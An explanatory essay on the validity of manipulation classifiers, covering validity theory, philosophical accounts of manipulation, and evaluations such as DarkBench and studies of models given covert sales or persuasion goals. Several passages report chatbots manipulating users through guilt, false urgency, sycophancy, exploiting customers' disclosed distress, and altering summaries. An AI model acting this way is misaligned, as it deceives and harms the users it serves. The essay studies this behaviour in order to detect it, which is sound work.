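# Do manipulation classifiers measure manipulation? Construct, convergent and predictive evidence

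## Manipulation classifiers and what it means for their scores to be valid

A manipulation classifier, or detector, is a program that takes in text and returns a label or score for manipulation. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning, though philosophers and computer scientists define it more precisely in different ways. Some detectors return a yes or no for a whole conversation, while others return a number between 0 and 1 or the names of particular tactics, such as guilt-tripping and false urgency. Detectors are attractive because they can go through a million conversations, which no team of human readers could do.

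People can count the words in a message, but they have to infer whether it is manipulative. Psychologists call something inferred in this way a construct. Since the 1950s, they have argued about what justifies the claim that a questionnaire measures a construct such as anxiety, which they call the question of validity. The same question applies to the claim that a classifier's score measures manipulation.

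### How a detector turns text into a score

In an invented exchange, Dana texts her brother that she can't lend him money this month. He replies, "After everything I did when Mum was ill, I suppose I know where I stand. I need it by tonight."

One kind of detector is a fine-tuned model. It starts as a fairly small language model that has already learned the general patterns of English (RoBERTa, from 2019, is a common choice). Engineers feed it thousands of labelled texts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that its output moves towards 1 for texts labelled "manipulative" and towards 0 for the rest. For the brother's message, such a model might return 0.83. Whoever runs it chooses the cut-off, often 0.5, above which a text is flagged. Nobody gives the model a definition of "manipulative", so the word's working meaning comes from the examples and the people who labelled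 them. The score is closer to an estimate of how likely a text like this one is to carry the label than to a measure of how manipulative it is, so a crude but harmless guilt trip can easily outscore a subtle message that ruins someone.

The other common kind is an LLM judge, a large general-purpose language model that gets written instructions along with the text. *CLAIM* (2025), a system for analysing courtroom dialogue, instructs the model to answer yes or no, then name the main manipulator, then pick techniques from a fixed list. For Dana's exchange, such a judge might answer "Yes", name the brother, and pick guilt-tripping and false urgency. *DialogGuard* (2025) uses a three-point scale, where 0 is neutral or supportive, 1 is possible manipulation and 2 is clear deception, coercion or exploitation. The description of level 1 includes persuasive techniques and emotional appeals, so an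 honest charity letter could also score 1.

Researchers who want a finer score from a judge must also decide how to obtain it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the probability of the word "Yes" for the models they ran themselves, but asked the commercial models to state a likelihood from 0 to 100. These are different quantities, so a probability of 0.83 may not be equivalent to a stated likelihood of 83.

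The zero-shot prompt in *CLAIM* doesn't define manipulation. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, calls this definitional opacity. The researcher supplies the construct's name, and the model's training supplies its content, which nobody can inspect. Worked examples in the prompt can improve a model's results without doing much to define the construct. In *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (2025), adding a few examples improved the smallest Llama model's results by 34 percent. But Pita describes an experiment in which Min and colleagues gave the worked examples random labels, and performance across twelve model configurations fell by at most 5 percent, because the examples were mostly cueing associations the models already had.

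The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each of several moral themes, it found about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as being about authority. When they listed all the themes in one question, it marked far too many comments. So it makes sense to treat the model and its prompt together as the instrument, and a change to either as a new instrument.

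Fine-tuned detectors outperformed LLM judges in a study by Jiang and colleagues. The study built customer-service assistants with a hidden sales goal and looked for replies that used something a customer had disclosed, such as distress or money trouble, to push the company's preferred option. The fine-tuned detectors identified these replies with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. LLM judges with no training examples averaged at most 62%, on test sets where guessing gets 50%. Some of that gap probably reflects familiarity with the labelling convention, since the detectors had trained on labels made the same way as the test labels.

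### One score, several claims

The same 0.83 supports quite different claims depending on who is using it.

In model evaluation, individual scores hardly matter. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, compared how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues when they instructed it to and when they only gave it a covert goal. They call this frequency propensity and use it as a stand-in for process harm, the wrong done by the attempt itself. They separately measured efficacy, the change in people's beliefs and behaviour, as a stand-in for damage to people's interests. An evaluator who compares propensities can tolerate a fair number of scoring mistakes, provided that they affect both sides of the comparison equally.

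Classifier errors matter more when monitoring real conversations. Jiang and colleagues imagine this being done by a platform that hosts many companies' assistants, or by a consumer-protection body reading complaint transcripts. Either would use the scores to claim how much manipulation is happening or which company is responsible. If manipulation is rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones.

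They also mention a browser extension that warns the customer. Such a warning is about one message from one sender. If Dana's phone warns her that her brother is manipulating her, she needs that warning to be correct, and a program that is right on average can still be wrong about him.

Researchers want to use the score as a variable in a statistical analysis, so they need differences in the score to track differences in manipulation. Errors that correlate with who is speaking can produce spurious findings. Pita describes how Ashwin and colleagues used language models to code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. For low educational ambition, they were large enough to reverse the sign of a relationship.

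### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Whether a classifier is valid depends on what its scores are meant to measure and which decision they will inform. This idea is central to Messick's theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He attributes validity to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, rather than to the test itself. He had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity comes in degrees and that new findings can raise or lower it.

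Messick names two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, like a detector that catches guilt trips but not misleading omissions. Or it can be too broad and also pick up something outside the construct, like a detector whose scores rise with rudeness. He thought every assessment has both problems to some extent.

The older account comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when a construct has no accepted criterion, a test of it should be judged against a nomological network. This is the set of lawful relations that a theory predicts between the construct, other constructs and observable things. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That is enough if the aim is only to predict sweating, but a critic could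 still argue that X measures academic ambition rather than anxiety. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These further results make ambition look unlikely and increase confidence that X measures anxiety.

A manipulation score would need its own network. Scores should rise when an experimenter instructs a writer to manipulate, and they should agree with the judgments of careful readers. They should not rise just because the writer is angry or has a good argument. Whether they should also predict changed beliefs depends on the theory. Akbulut and colleagues hold that a manipulative attempt harms its target whether or not it succeeds, so on their view a detector could measure manipulation well and still predict belief change poorly. Someone who counts only successful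 influence as manipulation would say such a detector had failed. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this problem, using "aggressiveness" as their example. If one person uses the word for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't.

They also didn't assume that expert judgement was better than a test. A psychiatrist may rate a patient as rigid because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, and it isn't obvious that this rating is more accurate than the test it is used to check. The same doubt applies to reference labels, the human judgements that researchers check a classifier against. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. They later trusted it over that sense because its readings were consistently related to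 melting points and gas pressures. A classifier could in principle come to be trusted over its annotators in the same way, but its scores would first need to show similarly consistent relationships with other evidence.

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned validation into the checking of an argument: write down every inference between the raw response and the final use, then ask how plausible each one is. For a warning on Dana's phone the list might run:

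1. The program would give the brother's message about the same score tomorrow, or with a trivial change of wording.
2. High scores go with manipulation, and not just with talk of money or family quarrels.
3. That holds for this message, although the program has never seen the rest of the siblings' history.
4. Dana will be better off for the warning.

A good benchmark result is partial evidence for the second item. The last needs a different study. Messick would count bad consequences against validity only where they come from a fault in the measurement, for example if the detector kept flagging the blunt phrasing of people writing in a second language. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that support for what a score means and support for using it are incompatible concerns, and that one word should not cover both. Researchers can easily address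 his objection for detectors by reporting the two kinds of evidence separately and not treating evidence for the meaning as evidence for the use.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This suggests a controlled experiment for detectors, using rewritten messages. The score should change when a rewrite alters only the manipulation, with topic, length and tone fixed, but not when it alters only the tone. The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. If "manipulation" is a loose family of tactics with no common underlying attribute, a single manipulation score has nothing to measure, although separate scores for the separate tactics might still be valid.

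In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) weighs these accounts for tests of AI capabilities and sides with Cronbach and Meehl, partly to avoid the causal account's strong assumptions about what exists. Cronbach and Meehl's account seems the right one to work with for manipulation too, and researchers who adopt it can still run Borsboom's experiment.

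The accounts draw on much the same kinds of evidence. Content evidence concerns whether a measure covers all the forms the construct takes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists three external kinds: convergent evidence (association with related measures), discriminant evidence (little or no association with unrelated ones) and predictive evidence (correlation with later outcomes). The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that shows convergent and discriminant evidence together. Messick adds evidence about whether the process that produces the score matches the theory.

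Most published text classifiers have very little of this evidence. Low, Mair and colleagues observe in *Text Psychometrics* that language-processing studies in psychology mainly report how well a program predicts human labels, and skip checks that would be expected of a questionnaire. Questionnaires may not always get these checks either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test the networks that Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

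### The statistics

Suppose human readers review 1,000 messages and label 100 as manipulative. A classifier flags 120 messages, including 70 of the 100 that the readers labeled manipulative. Most of the figures below come from this invented example.

| Statistic | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | How consistently an instrument gives the same result for the same text | Two runs give the same label to 980 of 1,000 messages: 98% |
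| Accuracy | Share of all labels that match the reference labels | 70 correct flags and 850 correct passes: 92% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 70 of 120: 58% |
| Recall | Share of manipulative messages that the detector flags | 70 of 100: 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two raters beyond chance; 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect | Chance alone gives 80.4% agreement, so kappa is (92 − 80.4) / (100 − 80.4) = 0.59 |
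| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus actual disagreement divided by chance disagreement; works for any number of raters | 1 − (8% / 19.6%) = 0.59 |
| Correlation (r) | How closely two scores follow a straight line together, from −1 to 1; its square is the share of variance in common | r = 0.40 means 16% in common |
| Odds ratio | Odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another; 1 means no difference | 30 of 100 people change their minds after flagged chats, 20 of 100 after unflagged ones: (30/70) / (20/80) = 1.7 |

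Accuracy is misleading when manipulation is rare. A program that never flags anything would be 90% accurate on this test but have a kappa of 0.

Agreement also depends on what the raters are judging. In the customer-service study by Jiang and colleagues, the two LLM judges that supplied the labels reached an alpha of 0.85 on whether a reply pushed the company's option, but only 0.60 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. Agreement between two human annotators fell similarly, from a kappa of 0.90 to 0.69. The researchers built their detection sets only from replies on which the judges agreed. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes many of the doubtful cases, so the 79% may well overstate how well the detectors perform.

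High reliability is easy to get from a language model and is weak evidence of validity. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act, whose senders had also filled in a survey. A large model rated each text five times for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The ratings were almost identical across runs, with intraclass correlations (a measure of consistency across repeated ratings) above 0.99. Their correlations with the senders' own survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The model may still have read the texts correctly, because its ratings measured how prominently a text voiced a concern, while the survey recorded how strongly the sender reported holding it. Business associations especially voiced more concern in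 public than they reported in the survey. But an analyst who used the text scores as a measure of private attitudes would have been wrong, despite the near-perfect reliability.

### High accuracy, wrong thing

A detector can do well on every agreement figure in the table and still measure something other than manipulation. Suppose a company builds a test set from 500 manipulative messages in a collection of scam reports and 500 ordinary messages from its own support desk. Money is mentioned in 470 of the scam messages and 30 of the support messages. A model fine-tuned on similar data learns, in effect, to flag any mention of money. On this test set, its accuracy, precision and recall are all 94%, and its kappa is 0.88.

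In a second test, half the manipulative messages and half the ordinary ones mention money. The same program's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance. It flags a bank's polite reminder about a late payment but not "If you loved me, you'd stop seeing those friends." The program was detecting mentions of money in both tests, but from the first test alone, nobody could have distinguished that from detecting manipulation.

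Real models behave like this. Pita cites work by McCoy and colleagues on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models had learned to predict that it did whenever the sentences shared most of their words. On test cases built so that this rule fails, they scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

Human labels won't always expose the shortcut, because human raters may use it too. In another study that Pita describes, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters score speed-dating transcripts for attraction, then checked which pairs had exchanged contact details. The model and the raters agreed modestly with each other, at correlations from 0.21 to 0.35, but their scores correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, though in these conversations it weakly predicted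 that the pair would exchange details. This is one study, and it concerns prediction more than labelling. But a detector and its annotators could likewise agree because they share a mistaken folk theory of what manipulation sounds like, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the mistake.

Jiang and colleagues balanced their data so that every combination of scenario, customer situation, model and message type had as many manipulative replies as clean ones. A classifier that only detected talk of money would have failed on this data. As a check, they also trained a classifier on the customer's message alone, which by design carried no information about the label.

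Pita goes further and proposes splitting the construct into small yes-or-no questions, each with a quoted passage as evidence, and combining the answers by a written rule. A reader could then see whether the score depended entirely on "mentions money". The procedure has not yet been fully demonstrated, and Pita acknowledges that it takes the theory of the construct as given. If that theory is mistaken, the procedure will yield a sound measure of the wrong construct.

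## What manipulation is and how much of it text can show

Pita's warning about mistaken theories matters here because philosophers have not settled on a theory of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya into doing something and tries other means. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, or threaten to sulk. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, warn her that her friends will disapprove, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but it is much harder to say what they have in common or which of them a stranger could recognise from a transcript.

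### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat persuasion as the general category, with rational persuasion and manipulation inside it. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Their definition of a manipulative AI output has three parts:

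1. It is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

They admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session, and a detector that returns one label per conversation has to classify the whole session as manipulative or not.

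In their scheme, deception is the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. But Irving can also manipulate Tonya by playing on her guilt, without telling her anything untrue. Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation, the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote, leaves them alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

A nudge is a subtle, deliberate and non-coercive influence towards a better choice, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90% survive it than if she says 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that she has to frame the odds one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't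 excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for the same job out of the door. But the surgeon's sentence reads the same whether she chose the framing to steer the patient or out of habit.

### Five accounts and the cases that trouble them

The most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. Nothing on Irving's list works that way, since Tonya still deliberates when she feels guilty. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulative, which is far too broad because it would include graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview.

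Some philosophers now say instead that manipulation damages reasoning. According to Massimo Renzo, the manipulator uses the target's own deliberation and makes it fall short, so that the target does something she has no good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This account works well for guilt trips, but applying it requires deciding which reasons matter (moral ones, prudential ones, or whatever Tonya takes her reasons to be), and philosophers don't agree on that.

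Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it fixes on something that matters little to the choice. Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may not have given his parents any false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure works through akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement, so parents who give in have also made a mistake. Some may have, but others might reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging.

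Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) applies the term in its title to definitions like Noggle's, which depend on what the influencer intends. A man who terrifies his neighbours about a danger he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating them if his own standards decide the matter, but he may be if the standard is objective.

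Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* they add that it targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. On their account, the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits gaslighting and misdirection, but not manipulation that the target notices. Suppose Dana won't lend her brother money, so he brings up their mother's illness, and she knows what he is doing. Some philosophers have replied that only the intention needs to be hidden. But Dana's brother doesn't hide his intention either, since he tells her he wants the money by tonight.

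Klenk starts from open cases like this one in *(Online) Manipulation*. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the target. The word "careless" is misleading, because a good con artist plans with great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk therefore speaks of indifference instead, since the con artist is indifferent to whether his victim has good reasons. The definition may still be too broad. It seems to cover a job candidate who wears a smart suit because it impresses people and never asks whether it gives them a reason to hire him.

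The last account treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. The account fails as a complete definition because Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most of the account's supporters, though, claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Some pressure also isn't manipulative, such as a landlord's plain statement that late rent costs an extra £20. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* says more generally that manipulation fills only part of the vast area between persuasion and coercion. Joel Rudinow's early remedy was to count pressure as manipulation only when it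 plays on a supposed weakness of the target.

A few philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argues that the word is tied to a list of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees and there is no sharp boundary. If they are right, it is reasonable for a classifier to give a score between 0 and 1, but a cut-off at 0.5 is a convention.

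### What a judge would need to know

Each account calls for different facts, and a transcript supplies only some of them.

| Account | A judge needs to know | In the transcript | Usually missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassed or damaged reasoning | How the message affected the target's reasoning | The arguments and appeals, and the target's replies | How the target actually decided |
| Faulty mental state | Whether the claims are true and the emotions fit the situation; on Noggle's version, what the influencer intended | The claims and the emotional appeals | The facts, and the influencer's own beliefs |
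| Hidden influence | What the influencer was doing, and whether the target could easily have noticed | Anything the influencer disclosed, and any objection from the target | Undisclosed goals and payments |
| Careless influence | Whether the influencer cared if the method revealed reasons | The reasons offered, or their absence | Why the influencer chose this method |
| Pressure | What refusal would cost this target, and whether the pressure plays on a weakness | Threats, deadlines and repeated requests | The target's circumstances and the history between the two |

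Anne Barnhill's variant of the faulty-state account also requires that the influence make the person fall short in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or are likely not to be in this context. A judge applying this definition needs to know what would be good for Tonya, which she may not have mentioned.

Text shows manipulation best when manipulation is understood as pressure, because a reader can count repeated requests, such as forty requests for a phone. A long transcript can also include both a statement and its later denial ("I never said that"), even if they are three pages apart. A detector that reads one message at a time misses both the repetition and the contradiction.

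Intent is the hardest item, and some philosophers doubt that manipulation requires conscious intent. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. The problem is worse with AI systems. An algorithm that tests many versions of a notification and keeps whatever holds people's attention may select one that would plainly be manipulative if a person had picked it. One could say that the algorithm can't manipulate, that manipulation needs no intent, or that the designers manipulated by not taking enough care. Klenk's account is useful here because it doesn't require showing that the software has any intent.

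Working definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid intent by asking what an output is *likely* to do. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on that work, describe manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing someone's capacity to reason. They knew the model's goal in their experiments because they had written it into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Outsiders seldom have that information. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who built *DarkBench*, a set of test prompts for manipulative design in chatbots, note that they could not systematically test commercial chatbots' system prompts because those prompts are private.

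Even with intent dropped from it, the definition can't be applied from the text alone, because whether an output is likely to degrade people's decision-making is an empirical question about people. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the line of argument in Susser et al., holds that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it.

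### The same words with a different status

When a booking assistant writes, "Only two seats left at this price," it tells the customer something useful if the claim is true, but if there are sixty seats left, it gives her a false belief and makes her feel rushed for no reason.

Suppose it sends this sentence 1,000 times, and the sentence is true 700 times and false 300 times. A program whose only input is the sentence must return the same score every time. It will be right 70% of the time if it passes every message and 30% if it flags every one. More training data can't raise its accuracy above 70%, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to tell the true cases from the false ones. A well-calibrated program might return 0.3 each time, which would help a regulator estimate how many customers were misled but not identify which ones. A much simpler program that could check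 the seat inventory would make no mistakes.

Even the inventory doesn't settle whether the assistant manipulated anyone. If the seat count was false because of a stale data feed, the message wasn't manipulative on an account that requires intent. If the count was true, but the company shows it only because hurried customers compare fewer prices, Klenk could still call it manipulative. In a related case, El-Sayed and colleagues class the promise of a reward as deceptive only if the reward never comes, so someone scoring the message on the day it was sent couldn't yet tell whether it was deceptive.

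A doctor accurately tells a patient with badly diseased arteries, "If you keep smoking, there's a good chance you'll lose this leg." She means to frighten him and does, but on Noggle's account this isn't manipulation, because fear suits the situation. Nor is it fearmongering, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as exaggerating or inventing dangers. The same sentence would be fearmongering if she said it to a man whose circulation is fine. The difference is in the medical record, and a detector that flags every appeal to fear would treat the two cases alike. If the doctor also lets the first patient see how disappointed she will be in him if he keeps smoking, the pressure account applies, even though her warning was accurate.

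In the third case, two chatbots each tell a user, "For what you've described, I'd go with the Northgate policy." The operator of one earns an undisclosed commission from the insurer. On the hidden-influence account, that chatbot's recommendation looks manipulative if the commission shaped it and the user couldn't easily have found out. On Noggle's account, much depends on whether the operator meant the user to believe the advice was impartial. If the policy really is the best one for her, Barnhill's condition about self-interest is probably not met, and the three accounts no longer agree, even though every fact is known. More context would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the accounts would still disagree about what "manipulation" means.

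Jiang and colleagues could label their customer-service replies with some confidence because they had written the hidden sales goals themselves. Someone reading transcripts from a real insurer's chatbot would see only the recommendation, not any sales goal behind it.

### How working schemes narrow the construct

People who build detectors can't wait for philosophers to agree, so they choose a list of things to look for. El-Sayed and colleagues drew theirs from a literature review and workshops with academics. It has six mechanisms, which break down into 37 features of a model:

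- trust and rapport, including flattery and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)
- anthropomorphism, such as saying "I" or simulating feelings
- personalisation, such as adapting to a user's views
- deception and lack of transparency, including fake expertise
- manipulative strategies, including gaslighting, threats and scapegoating
- alteration of the choice environment, including anchoring and cherry-picking

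This list of ways AI systems persuade includes many that aren't manipulation, such as politeness. The researchers rank personalisation as low risk, because telling someone who cares about emissions that the train pollutes less is ordinary good argument. They rank deception and manipulative strategies as the highest risk, and say the list isn't comprehensive.

Akbulut and colleagues took eight cues from this work: playing on guilt, playing on fear, playing on the wish to fit in with other people, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, maligning an out-group, making false promises, and creating a false sense of urgency or scarcity. The experts they consulted, from psychology, sociology, political science and economics, judged these eight the most important for tracking threats to people's deliberation. Most of the cues correspond to just one of the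 six mechanisms, manipulative strategies.

DarkBench adapts the idea of "dark patterns", website and app designs that trick people, and tests for six categories. Brand bias means favouring the developer's own products, user retention means cultivating a false friendship, and sneaking means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it. The other three are sycophancy, anthropomorphisation and harmful generation. Kran and colleagues derived the categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and don't claim to cover every motive a developer might have. They mention nagging and "confirmshaming" (wording the option to decline so that the user feels bad about choosing it) as patterns that might appear in other products.

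| Tactic | El-Sayed and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Kran and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals to guilt or fear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure to conform | Yes | Yes | No |
| False urgency or scarcity | Not by name | Yes | No |
| Threats | Yes | No | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Posing as a person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cherry-picked facts | Yes | No | No |
| Favouring the developer's products | Not by name | No | Yes |
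| Helping a user do something harmful | No | No | Yes |

The eight cues and the six DarkBench categories barely overlap. A chatbot that flatters its users and pretends to be in love with them could do terribly on DarkBench and show none of the eight cues, while one that frightens people about immigrants could do well on DarkBench and show some of the cues. Both results might be reported as a rate of manipulation.

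The eight cues clearly measure manipulation too narrowly, a problem Messick calls construct under-representation. Akbulut and colleagues use a definition that includes misrepresenting information, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking, which includes sharing information selectively. None of the cues covers selective presentation, so a model could score zero while thoroughly misleading someone with carefully chosen true statements. The experiments had the model argue for one side of a question, so selective presentation was probably very common, but it added nothing to the count.

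The opposite fault, measuring too broadly, is construct-irrelevant variance. For instance, DarkBench's harmful generation category covers a chatbot's willingness to write a story that could serve as misinformation or to give advice on committing a crime. Kran and colleagues include it because they consider such output universally undesirable. That is a good reason to test for it, but a chatbot doesn't manipulate users by giving them the criminal advice they asked for.

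Including harmful generation, a category that mostly concerns compliance, also affects which models look worse. DarkBench's overall figure is the average of six category rates, and GPT-4o does slightly worse (55%) than Gemini 1.5 Flash (53%). Without that category, GPT-4o's average falls to about 50% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rises to about 57%. Both are 2024 models, and the recalculation uses published rates rounded to two decimals. Reading the overall figures as measures of manipulation would therefore put the two models in the wrong order.

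Sneaking was the most common pattern, appearing in 79% of the conversations that tested for it. A model that changes the meaning of a paragraph while summarising it may be steering the reader or may just be bad at summarising, and the altered summary looks the same either way. If weaker models make more such errors, part of the sneaking rate measures competence.

### What a cue count can support

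A count of cues can be a good measure of whether a text contains the listed tactics but a poor measure of whether it is manipulative. In Kane's terms, moving from the first claim to the second takes an extra inference. That inference can fail in both directions, since the doctor's warning contains a cue but isn't manipulative, while the cherry-picker manipulates without using one. Whether making someone feel guilty is manipulative also depends on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if what Tonya plans to do is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative at all.

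Some evidence that seems to show that a score measures manipulation really supports the narrower claim that it detects particular tactics. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. A manipulation score should rise in this way, but the instruction told the model to use specific cues, so the rise mainly shows that the count detects those cues. A stronger test would tell a model to manipulate without specifying how, and check whether the count still rose.

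Text alone can't entirely settle even the smaller claim. Whether a message contains "false promises" or "false urgency" depends on facts that a program can't check if it sees only the message. It would be more accurate for the program to report "claims scarcity" and let someone who knows the inventory judge whether the claim is false. The totals also need careful interpretation, because Akbulut and colleagues report the share of responses with at least one cue, so a response with one mild appeal to guilt counts the same as one that combines five tactics.

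Still, there is a good case for cue lists. Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than isolating the feature that provoked the charge of manipulation and asking whether such influence is a problem. Allen Wood prefers to use words like "manipulation" for objective facts that can serve as reasons in a moral argument, without building condemnation into the definition. A label such as "threatens to withdraw friendship" comes close to what he wants. Someone who disputes the label can check it against the sentence, and an auditor can check a hundred such labels in an afternoon, but neither can do this with an unexplained score of 0.83.

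Annotators can also learn a list of eight definitions with examples more easily than a theory of autonomy, and members of the public can learn to notice a false deadline. But Akbulut and colleagues concede that their cues lack precise linguistic markers and leave room for interpretation. A published list also shows developers what to train out of a model, though that training would leave cherry-picking in place if the list omitted it.

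The wording of the output therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the program on Dana's phone displays, "This message appeals to guilt and sets a deadline." Both statements are true, and the program can highlight the words that support them. "Your brother is manipulating you" depends on facts the program doesn't have, such as what he did when their mother was ill and whether he has asked like this before. Dana knows those facts, so she can judge for herself whether he is manipulating her.

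## Agreement between classifiers and human judges

Researchers who test a manipulation classifier rarely have access to someone who knows the people involved well enough to judge the message. Instead, they ask other people to read the text, use their labels as the reference, and report how often the classifier's labels match. High agreement can be good evidence for the classifier, but it can also occur because the texts were easy, because the readers had already seen the classifier's answer, or because the label is so rare that almost any two raters would agree.

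### How Google DeepMind tested its judge

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an LLM judge to count their eight manipulative cues. To check it, they assembled 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some synthetic and others from early versions of their experiments. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and additional ones from experts and their own team. Each annotation concerns one cue in one reply, so the crowd workers provided an average of about 1.4 annotations for each of the 3,992 combinations of cue and reply.

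They built two test sets. The clear set had obvious examples and non-examples of each cue, labelled by between two and five outside experts, who were professors studying manipulation, deception, persuasion or influence. The judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938 against their labels.

The challenge set contained up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged for each cue. An updated version labelled them again, and two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. Accuracy fell to 0.573 and precision to 0.699.

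Akbulut and colleagues give no recall for the challenge set, but the updated judge's precision of 0.699 and accuracy of 0.573 imply that recall was at most about 76%, provided that the published figures pool all the cues. Suppose the set had 1,000 replies and the judge flagged 600. Then 419 of those flags would be correct. With 573 correct labels in total, the judge would also have been right to leave 154 replies unflagged, and it would have missed 246 that contained the cue. Its recall would be 419 out of 665, or 63%. In this case, a program that flagged every reply would have been right 665 times, compared with the judge's 573.

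### Why neither test set shows the error in ordinary use

The judge's 43% error rate on the challenge set probably overstates how often it mislabels replies in real conversations. The challenge set contains no obvious negatives, but most replies in a real conversation contain nothing like a guilt trip or a false deadline, and the judge probably labels nearly all of these correctly.

The challenge set also leaves out some mistakes, because it contains only replies that an earlier version of the same judge flagged as suspicious. If both versions fail to detect some subtle form of guilt-tripping, replies of that kind never entered the set and couldn't be counted as misses. The judge could therefore have perfect recall on the challenge set but poor recall overall.

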